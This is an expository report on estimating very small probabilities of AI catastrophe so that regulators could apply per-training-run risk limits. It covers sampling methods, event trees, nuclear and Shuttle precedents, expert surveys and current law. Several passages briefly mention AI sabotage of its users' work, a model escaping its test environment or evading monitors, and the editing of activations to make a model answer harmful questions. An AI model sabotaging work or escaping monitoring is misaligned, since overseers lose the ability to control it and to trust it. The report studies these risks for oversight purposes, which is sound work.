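Some newer methods can estimate probabilities that ordinary testing would miss. Importance sampling, for example, makes the rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues apply it to harmful answers in three steps:

1. They alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it works, to create an unsafe version that is more willing to answer harmful questions.
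2. They collect answers from the unsafe version and use another model to judge which are harmful.
3. They calculate how likely the original model was to give each harmful answer, compared with the unsafe version, and weight the answer accordingly.

If 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

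Angell and colleagues tried this on five open models with 313 harmful questions. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. Such rates matter because people can repeat a question. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when each was asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 attempts per question.

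The method requires access to a model's weights, which an outside inspector may not have, and the judge can make mistakes. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per question, which is too few to directly check estimates far below 1 in 10,000, such as the 1 in 8 million for the xenophobia question.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, could check much rarer events because they used tiny models with one, two or four layers. They estimated the chance that a random input would make a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs, and selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

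The best methods searched for inputs that led to the rare token, then corrected their estimates for that search. Another method split the activations from each run into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, which turned 65,000 real cases into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate, but it could produce an estimate without finding any input that led to the token. Before comparing the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates using the true probabilities, which a regulator would not have.

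Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found nothing and gave an estimate of zero. The recombination method usually overestimated the probability. Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, an event that requires 30 steps, each with a 50% chance once the previous one has happened, has a probability of about 1 in a billion.

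Parulekar and Liu's estimates were less biased than those from the recombination method but more scattered, and some were far too low. A regulator that worried most about missing a catastrophe might still prefer the recombination method, because its errors were usually on the cautious side. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety certification. They used the same tiny models, and nobody knows whether the results would hold for a modern one. Even the "true" probabilities were uncertain, since an event with a probability of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times in the 4.3 billion inputs.

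### Calculating a probability without samples

The Alignment Research Center wants to use a model's internal structure to estimate the risk of catastrophe, without finding an input that causes one. In its basic method, researchers join the model and a catastrophe detector into one network and describe the possible inputs as a probability distribution. They then approximate how each layer changes that distribution. The result is an estimate of the probability that the detector would flag a catastrophe.

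Suppose a detector flags an action only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of a flag is (1/100)<sup>20</sup>, or 10<sup>−40</sup>, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if the features always occur together, the probability is 1 in 100. An estimate that wrongly assumes independence can therefore be too low by 38 orders of magnitude.

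The Alignment Research Center gives an example of how its method can fail. A network calculates a complicated yes-or-no value twice and checks whether the two results match. They always do, but the layer-by-layer estimate puts the chance of a match at 50% because it treats the results as independent coin tosses.

The centre's researchers have since made progress with simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies untrained networks with random weights. In one test, its method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would be uninformative about probabilities much below 1 in 5,695, but the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%.

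In deeper networks, the methods developed by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues were less effective at a related task, estimating average outputs, and the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The larger obstacle is that training selects weights for what they make the network do, so researchers can't treat them as random. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues haven't yet extended their methods to trained networks, so the methods can't yet estimate the risk from any model that a regulator would want to assess.

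### Extrapolating from small tests to wide use

Another approach is to measure how risk grows in a small test and extend the trend. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), work done mostly at Anthropic, first estimates how likely each of several hundred test questions is to produce a harmful answer. It then fits a curve to the ten riskiest questions and uses that curve to predict how risky the worst question in a much larger set would be.

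For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions produces a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the worst of 1,000 does so 1 time in 1,000 (10⁻³). Asking ten times as many questions has reduced the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase, developers can predict, without running the larger tests, that the worst of 10,000 questions would produce a harmful answer about 1 time in 180, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 time in 50.

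Jones and colleagues tested their method with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the worst case among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value 72% of the time, but some were so far off that the average error was about fiftyfold. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. To save computation, in most of the tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although there are many ways to give the same instructions.

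Angell and colleagues avoided that shortcut by estimating the chance of any harmful answer. They used 30% of their reworded questions to predict the worst cases among the rest, and the predictions were close. But both groups drew their test questions and their "real" questions from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their questions in response to the model, and that people may use it in new settings. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, but going from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones would require a factor of a million.

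These forecasts could help a company decide whether a model needs better safeguards before release. They concern harmful answers, though, and most harmful answers don't lead to a catastrophe.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Every method of estimating a tiny probability relies on an argument, and the argument itself may be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg examine this problem using safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. They point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the argument is sound. The theory could be mistaken, the model could leave something out, or someone could have made an error in the calculation. The total risk is therefore

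(chance the argument is sound × risk if sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if flawed)

Suppose an argument gives a risk of 1 in a billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is

(0.999 × 10<sup>−9</sup>) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 10<sup>−6</sup>

This is about a thousand times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A lower calculated risk would barely reduce the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. If the argument above had given that figure, the total would still be about 1 in a million. Kent objected that some published limits on collider risk were too loose, but stricter calculated limits would not remove the possibility of a flaw.

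The risk if the argument is flawed is partly a matter of judgement. An arithmetic error in a collider safety report wouldn't make a disaster likely, and most physicists would probably still consider the machine safe. There is less reason for such confidence about frontier AI, where many researchers take seriously a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may also be too low an estimate for AI, given that OpenAI misjudged the abilities of a model it had already built. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10 and the risk if flawed is 1 in 100, the total risk is at least 1 in 1,000, however small the calculated risk is.

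A second argument can help if it relies on different assumptions. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 only if both are flawed. If their flaws are independent, the possibility of error adds 1 in a billion to the total risk. If one flaw in ten affects both arguments, it adds about 1 in 10 million. Assessors should therefore look for a different kind of evidence rather than have a second team repeat the same tests.

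The same calculation shows how sound an argument must be to support a given limit. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 when the argument is flawed, a limit of 5 in a million requires the chance of a flaw to be below 1 in 200. Careful reviewers might one day be able to defend that figure for a well-understood type of model. A limit of 1 in 2 billion for extinction would require the chance of a flaw to be below 1 in 2 million, and no one could credibly claim that level of confidence in an argument about a new AI system.

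## Building an estimate from causal models and expert judgement

Engineers often have to estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened and that nobody can stage. They usually break the accident into steps, estimate the chance of each step and multiply. This works best when some steps are common enough to measure, as pump failures are in a reactor. Few steps in a catastrophe caused by AI are common enough to measure, so experts have to estimate most of the probabilities.

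### A small event tree

An event tree starts with one event and branches wherever things could go well or badly. A fault tree works backwards, from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a regulator wants to know the chance that a planned training run will lead to a pandemic that kills a million people or more. With invented numbers, one path through the event tree might look like this:

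| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The run produces a model that could guide a small group in making a pandemic virus | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| A hostile group gets past the company's safeguards | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 |
| The group makes the virus and releases it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 |
| The outbreak kills at least a million people | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500,000 |

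The chance of the whole path is 2 in a million. The regulator must add the chances of the tree's other paths. For example, a group might steal the model's weights and remove the safeguards. If the chance of that is 1 in 100 for a capable model, and the other steps stay the same, theft adds 1 in a million. The total is 3 in a million, so the run would meet a limit of 5 in a million.

If the safeguards are ten times easier to get past, the second step has a 1 in 5 chance, the first path rises to 20 in a million, and the total rises to 21 in a million, about four times the limit. Two competent assessors could easily disagree by a factor of ten about safeguards that nobody has built yet. Smaller errors also compound, so if all four chances in the table are too low by a factor of two, the first path is 32 in a million rather than 2.

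The probability of each step also has to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. A group that can defeat the safeguards is probably more skilled than most, so it is also more likely to succeed in making the virus. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Adding detail makes this harder to fix, because the number of pairs of inputs that might be related rises from ten with five inputs to forty-five with ten.

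The tree also leaves out any disaster that the people who built it did not think of or had no time to include. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper suggested that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on total risk. A lower bound can be enough to show that a run exceeds the limit, but not that it stays within it.

### Fifty years of reactor estimates

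Nuclear regulators have the longest experience with this method. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first to use it at full scale. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the study team, which drew event trees for two American reactor designs. A tree might start with a broken cooling pipe and branch according to whether the electricity supply, the emergency cooling and the containment worked. The team used fault trees and records of equipment failures to estimate the chance that each system would fail. It concluded that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

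The physicist Harold Lewis led an official review of the study three years later. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues approved of the method but could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary, they believed the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error. Lewis agreed on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

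In a statement quoted by the campaign group WISE International, the commission then announced that it did not regard the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study was too pessimistic, with an average most likely 12 times too high, but also that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), the utilities' research institute thought the study had perhaps understated its errors, but not necessarily "greatly".

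The operating record since then allows a rough test of the estimate. American commercial reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years and had one major core melt, at Three Mile Island in 1979. If the study's rate was right, the chance of at least one was about 22%, so a single accident does not refute it. Worldwide, reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the three major accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, melted five cores. That is one core melt per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the study's rate. But Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. An analysis of one reactor at a time would not capture that shared cause.

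The study may therefore have been right to within a factor of ten, which is impressive for a first attempt. But learning even that took decades of operation at hundreds of reactors, and the comparison covers only core melts. The chance that a melt would kill thousands of people is much harder to check.

The study did better at identifying which failures mattered most. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. Lewis's group complained that regulators had not changed their priorities accordingly. A few months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a routine disturbance. A valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

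Later studies still had large gaps. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, complained that the studies assumed ageing did no damage, reactor vessels could not fail and workers made far fewer mistakes than they actually did. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisers replied that ignoring the method's benefits would be a "disservice to the nation". The commission still uses the method, but combines the numbers with engineering judgement.

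### The Space Shuttle

After the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought a flight was to end in disaster. Their answers ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose only one.

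*Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The managers' figure implied a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing a Shuttle by then. By the programme's end in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. Using what they had learned, its analysts later recalculated the risk of the earliest flights as roughly 1 in 10.

Hindsight may have made that last figure too high. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 10, NASA would have had only an 8% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before the *Challenger* disaster. But even 1 in 50 would have been 2,000 times the managers' estimate. The early estimates also missed hazards that engineers understood only later, such as foam breaking off the fuel tank, which destroyed *Columbia* in 2003. Frontier developers are more like NASA before its first shuttle launches than like an operator of a familiar reactor, and they too have managers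 who want to go ahead.

### From test scores to cyberattack losses

Cyberattacks are a good place to try the method on AI, because some of the steps have left records. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack for SaferAI. For each, they estimated

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

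They first estimated these values for attackers with almost no AI assistance, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. Then they asked how each value would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular problem from Cybench or BountyBench, two sets of hacking tests. SaferAI explains the general procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Its earlier paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked a single test to a single value.

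The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, but even this required up to 50 estimates from each person. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the person's confidence that the truth lay between them. The specialists estimated alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then estimated again. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets experts learn from each other without forcing them to agree.

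To combine the answers, a computer many times picked one specialist at random, drew a value for each step from that person's ranges, and multiplied the values. The spread of the results reflects both each specialist's uncertainty and the disagreement among them.

For the other scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers. In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage in the model was higher with the AI of late 2025. In the other two it appeared lower, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average.

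The team could compare the simulated experts with specialists on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the specialists' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The specialists' actual estimates of the added risk were in some cases more than ten times higher than the simulated experts'.

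The specialists also made mistakes. One gave a value that was one-third of the estimate without AI, perhaps after overlooking that estimate, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. With only nine specialists, such mistakes can affect the result. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that specialists could see where they disagreed, which is hard when everyone has only called a risk "high".

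These results also concern models far weaker than Astra, and cyberattacks are probably the easiest case for this method.

### Bands instead of exact numbers

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment that uses likelihood bands instead of exact probabilities. Assessors work through a long list of an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access, and imagine how each could lead to harm. They estimate the chance of every step in each scenario, much as in the event tree above. They then place the result in one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten, and one of six severity levels. The lowest severity level starts at one death and the highest at 500 million.

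The assessors must write down their evidence and assumptions. For example, if a test team got past a safety filter in 30% of its attempts, the assessors can use that result as partial evidence for one step in the causal model. When assessors disagree, they compare their reasons, and the final report uses the highest estimate still supported after the discussion. This guards against the tendency of groups to become too optimistic as they talk.

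Wide bands reflect the uncertainty in an estimate, but they are hard to use with a strict limit. A limit of 5 in a million lies inside the band from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, so the risk from a run in that band could be anywhere from a fifth of the limit to twice the limit. A limit of 1 in 2 billion, the share for one run under the strict extinction budget, falls between the two lowest bands. The bottom of the higher one is 1 in 100 million, and the top of the lower one is 1 in a trillion.

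The final report card also shows the highest risk level among the scenarios, not their sum. This keeps the worst danger visible, but a system with one scenario at that level gets the same overall rating as a system with fifty. A regulator with a risk budget would have to add up the scenarios' risks separately. The method's spreadsheet was still in early user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. They acknowledge that different assessors may not reproduce the same absolute risk levels.

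### Scenario writers and insurers

All these methods can estimate only the disasters that somebody has imagined. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, try to enlarge that set. They divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. An estimate based only on history counts the third group and treats the other two as impossible. Their proposal has three steps, which institutions would repeat regularly:

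1. Teams of writers produce detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost.
3. Decision-makers combine the results into an overall picture of the risk.

If the underwriters expected a particular attack once in 500 years and estimated the damage at $50 billion, that attack would add $100 million to the expected yearly loss. Carpenter and colleagues think the process could also correct excessive fear, because a vague disaster may seem less likely once somebody has to describe every step.

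*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) calls on the federal government to take an exercise from American terrorism insurance and run it for the most severe AI risks. In 2024, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The request specified the amount of explosive, the time of day and the wind direction.

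A risk limit needs estimates of both likelihood and loss, and the Atlanta precedent covers only loss. Insurers were told to assume that the bomb had gone off and estimate what it would cost, which they could do because they knew which buildings and workers they covered. They were not asked how likely the attack was, which is the harder question for AI. Insurers also have no special knowledge of human extinction. *Dark Speculation* supplies a mathematical model and a design for the institutions, but no estimate of any AI risk.

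### What company reports contain

AI companies' own risk reports usually don't calculate an overall probability of harm. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work of people who relied on it. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible, based on the company's monitoring and on tests of the model's behaviour and abilities, and did not give a probability.

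Even a careful report like this can be impossible to compare with a limit. One reader may take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, so they would disagree about whether the risk is within a limit of 5 in a million. The same problem exists across the field. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that the evidence on catastrophic risks still comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessments.

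### How far the experts disagree

Experts disagree about the size of the risk, which matters if the method depends on their judgement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed a 2023 survey that asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over the future. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Even with the most extreme tenth of the answers excluded, the rest ranged from 0% to 70%.

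*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 specialists on 24 risks. Over three rounds, the specialists could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. For 18 of the risks, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10%, assuming no new efforts to prevent it. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% when they assumed practical and affordable precautions.

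These numbers are far higher than those from forecasting tournaments, but the definitions of catastrophe differ. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify. In an earlier tournament, the threshold was about 800 million deaths, and estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The 18 risks also overlap, and Saeri and colleagues did not estimate a combined figure and warn against inferring one. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%.

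Different definitions cannot explain all the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament put the same question to AI specialists and to superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The specialists' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of discussion did not resolve the disagreement.

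The institute then tried a more intensive discussion with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. After weeks of reading and debate, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other. They also looked for events in the next few years that might settle the argument, but expected one of the best candidates to close only about a twentieth of the gap. Much of their disagreement was about broad questions of how the world works, such as how quickly technology changes society, and a workshop on one training run is unlikely to resolve those.

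Language models' answers vary much less than people's. Kauk asked 241 models the researchers' question, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. But the models were trained on much the same writing, including published surveys of experts, so the similarity of their answers is poor evidence that they are correct. The same caution applies to simulated experts like SaferAI's, whose narrow range of answers could be mistaken for knowledge.

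None of these surveys asked about a single run, but even the superforecasters' figure of 0.38% is far too high for the strictest limits. If that risk is divided equally among 2,000 runs before 2100, each run carries a risk of about 2 in a million, nearly 4,000 times the extinction limit of 1 in 2 billion. Sceptics and pessimists disagree enormously about the risk, but both would conclude that an average run exceeds that limit.

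### Whether soft numbers are worth having

Some specialists think estimates like these are too unreliable to use. At Jackson and colleagues' workshop, participants worried that detailed models built on thin evidence would look more accurate than they were. Small changes in the inputs can reverse a conclusion, and there are no past catastrophes to check it against. Ziosi and colleagues consider the limits of expert judgement about rare and severe AI harms a neglected problem.

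The usual reply is that a company already assumes some estimate of the risk whenever it decides to train a model, so it may as well write the estimate down. If its directors would refuse a run with a 1 in 100 chance of killing a million people, then by approving a run they imply that its risk is lower.

That is a good argument for making estimates, but it does not show that they are precise enough for a limit. The directors in this example only need to believe that the risk is below 1 in 100. To apply a limit of 5 in a million, they would have to distinguish between risks 2,000 times smaller. A rough estimate can show which side of the limit a risk is on when it is very far from the limit, as the superforecasters' estimate is for extinction, but not when the plausible range extends to both sides.

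Estimates are more dependable for comparisons, because some errors cancel out. Suppose the company in the event tree above can afford either better safeguards against misuse, which would make the second step ten times less likely, or better security, which would make theft ten times less likely. The safeguards would reduce the total risk by 1.8 in a million and the security by 0.9 in a million. If a group that had the model were a hundred times more likely to cause a pandemic than the assessors thought, the reductions would be 180 and 90 in a million. The safeguards would still reduce the risk twice as much, because both paths share the steps that the assessors got wrong.

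An error that affects only one path can change which precaution helps most. If the chance of theft were 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 100, better security would reduce the risk by 4.5 in a million and become the better choice. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but the same result for which precaution helps most, and that shared result is a better basis for a decision than either estimate.

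Ranking risks also requires large differences between their scores. The five most severe risks in Saeri and colleagues' survey scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, which is too close to rank them. Rankings can also change with the question asked. Unsafe reliance on AI came 20th out of 24 when specialists rated severity, but eighth when they chose the risks that most concerned them.

A regulator could use the same kind of comparison for training runs. If one team assessed ten similar runs with the same method, many of its errors would affect all ten estimates similarly, so the regulator could have some confidence about which runs to examine first. The comparison would be weakest for a run that used a new training method, because its dangers might not appear in the other nine assessments. The regulator could not decide from the ranking alone whether to allow all ten runs, some of them or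 none.

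## Judging an application and enforcing the limit

A hypothetical company applies to start a training run. The run's risk of causing an accident that kills a million people or more must not exceed 5 in a million, which is a total of 1 in 1,000 divided equally among 200 runs. The company's assessors have built causal models and consulted experts, and they report a range. Their median is 1 in a million, so they think the risk is as likely to be above that figure as below it. Their 95th percentile is 1 in 10,000, which means they see a 5% chance that the risk is higher than that. The regulator has to decide from this range whether to approve the run.

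### One estimate, two verdicts

Estimates that come from multiplying many uncertain steps often have a lognormal shape, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. On a bell curve, the 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the median. Here it is 100 times the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = ln(100) / 1.645 ≈ 2.8

The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e<sup>σ²/2</sup>, which is about 50 in this case.

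| Measure | Estimated risk | Result under a limit of 5 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in a million | Passes |
| Mean | 50 in a million | Fails, at ten times the limit |
| 95th percentile | 100 in a million | Fails, at twenty times the limit |

A simpler example shows why the mean is so much higher than the median. If there is a 95% chance that the risk is 1 in a million and a 5% chance that it is 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in a million, but the mean is about 51 in a million, almost all of which comes from the 5% chance of the higher risk.

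The mean is the right measure for a risk budget because the mean risks of individual runs, unlike the medians, add up to the total for all runs. If the regulator approved 200 runs like this one, their mean risks would total 1%, ten times the budget. A regulator that recorded only the medians would think it had used a fifth of the budget.

Nuclear regulators use the mean for much the same reason. The NRC's 1986 safety goals call for mean estimates, though staff must also examine the uncertainty behind them. In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed using the median to judge radiation doses from a planned nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, after the first 10,000 years. A few extreme simulations could not dominate the median, but the EPA's final rule in 2008 used the mean. For chemicals that may cause cancer, the EPA has traditionally preferred a plausible upper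 bound, so that any error is likely to overstate the risk.

An upper bound protects people better when assessors are overconfident, but it can reject runs that would fit within the risk budget. A run with a median risk of 4 in a million and a 95th percentile of 6 in a million has a mean of about 4.1 in a million. Two hundred such runs would stay within the budget, but each would fail a test based on the 95th percentile.

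The mean also has a weakness. In the company's estimate, about 88% of the mean comes from the highest 5% of the range, which the assessors know least about. A regulator could reasonably use the mean to decide whether a run passes and the upper bound to decide how closely to examine it. The invented application would then fail, and the company would have to add safeguards or find evidence that rules out the worst cases.

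### Who has to prove what

Under the same distribution, the risk has about a 28% chance of exceeding the limit. The decision therefore depends on the burden of proof, which can matter more than where the limit is set. If the regulator must show that a run is probably too dangerous, it has to approve this one. If the company must show with 95% confidence that the run is within the limit, the regulator has to refuse, and the run would pass only if the limit were twenty times higher.

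There are good reasons to place the burden of proof on the company. It has the models, the test results and the staff who understand them, and it will receive most of the profit. It can also reduce the uncertainty by doing more research, which a regulator usually can't do. Anthropic's draft federal bill would instead have required officials to establish that a catastrophe was imminent.

But a demand for 95% confidence about very rare events would stop almost every run. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* sets a more achievable requirement. The people responsible for a military system must show that they looked for every measure that could reduce the risk, and explain why they chose some and rejected others. A company could do this for a training run even if its risk estimate was very uncertain.

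Somebody still has to accept the risk that remains. The University of York's *Risk acceptance*, part of its guidance on robots and autonomous systems, notes that some regulators have clear criteria for accepting risk, such as ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), while others need a more ad hoc justification. Accepting the risk from frontier AI requires this more ad hoc justification.

The company can organise its proof as a safety case. The main claim might be that the run's mean risk is below 5 in a million. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the model can't get out of its test environment, that monitors would notice if it tried, and that staff would stop the run in time. For each claim, the company must provide evidence and an honest estimate of the chance that the claim is wrong. If the 5% case in the simpler example is the one where monitoring fails, the company knows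 to test the claim about monitoring next.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for its training runs. It acknowledges that making these safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

### Checking at several points

A single decision before the run can't use the information that the run produces. The company could instead ask for permission to train as far as a first checkpoint, then test the model there and apply to continue.

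Suppose that of the total risk of 50 in a million, 2 in a million comes before the checkpoint. After it, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the model has abilities the safeguards can't handle, and continuing with such a model would carry a risk of 480 in a million. Otherwise the remaining risk is negligible. If the tests catch every dangerous model and the company then stops, the total falls to 2 in a million and the run meets the limit. If the tests miss one dangerous model in five, the total is

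2 + (1/10 × 1/5 × 480) = 11.6 in a million

and the run fails. To pass, the tests would have to catch at least fifteen dangerous models in every sixteen.

Checkpoints could make some runs acceptable that would otherwise exceed the risk limit, as long as the tests are good and the company stops when the results require it. Stopping becomes harder as the run goes on and the company spends more. The regulator should agree with the company beforehand on which results would end the run, and it must count the risk from every stage against a single limit for the whole run.

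Another check is needed before the company's own staff start using the model widely. The model may then gain access to the company's code and start helping to build its successor, and the tests during training may not have covered these uses.

### What current law requires

The most detailed current rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. The code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that companies that sign it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove their compliance with the AI Act in other ways.

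The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* asks companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm but lets them do so in words, so a company could describe a risk as "unlikely" with a "high" impact and give no figures. Companies must also define risk tiers in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and justify how they use them to decide that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, this stops companies from using their discretion around the time of release.

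The code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and people getting around the safeguards. These are the right concerns, but the company chooses the size of the margin. In the invented application, if the company compared its median with the limit, a fivefold margin would put the run exactly at the limit and let it pass, while a tenfold margin would stop it.

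In principle, the code applies to a training run in progress. A company may proceed with a model's development only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It must also carry out lighter tests at trigger points, which it can set by time, computation or stage of development, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. But nobody outside the company has to approve the start of a run, and the full assessment and the report justifying the decision to the EU's AI Office need only be finished before the model goes on the market.

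California's SB 53 also lets the company set the standard. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they assess them. They must also describe how they review the risks when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a large enough model, but starting a run doesn't trigger a review.

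One provision could still support a per-run limit, because it allows fines for large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. If a company wrote into its framework that it would start no run with a mean risk above 5 in a million, California's attorney general could sue it for breaking that promise. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, and the company could remove the promise by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days.

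New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law has much the same definitions, thresholds and structure as the other two. DLA Piper (2026) also finds the three very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires audits. The Illinois duties include a report before a company deploys a new model and a plan for the risks of internal use (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

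Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Violations after the first can cost up to $3 million. The audit checks compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its procedures without finding out whether 1 in a million was a sensible estimate.

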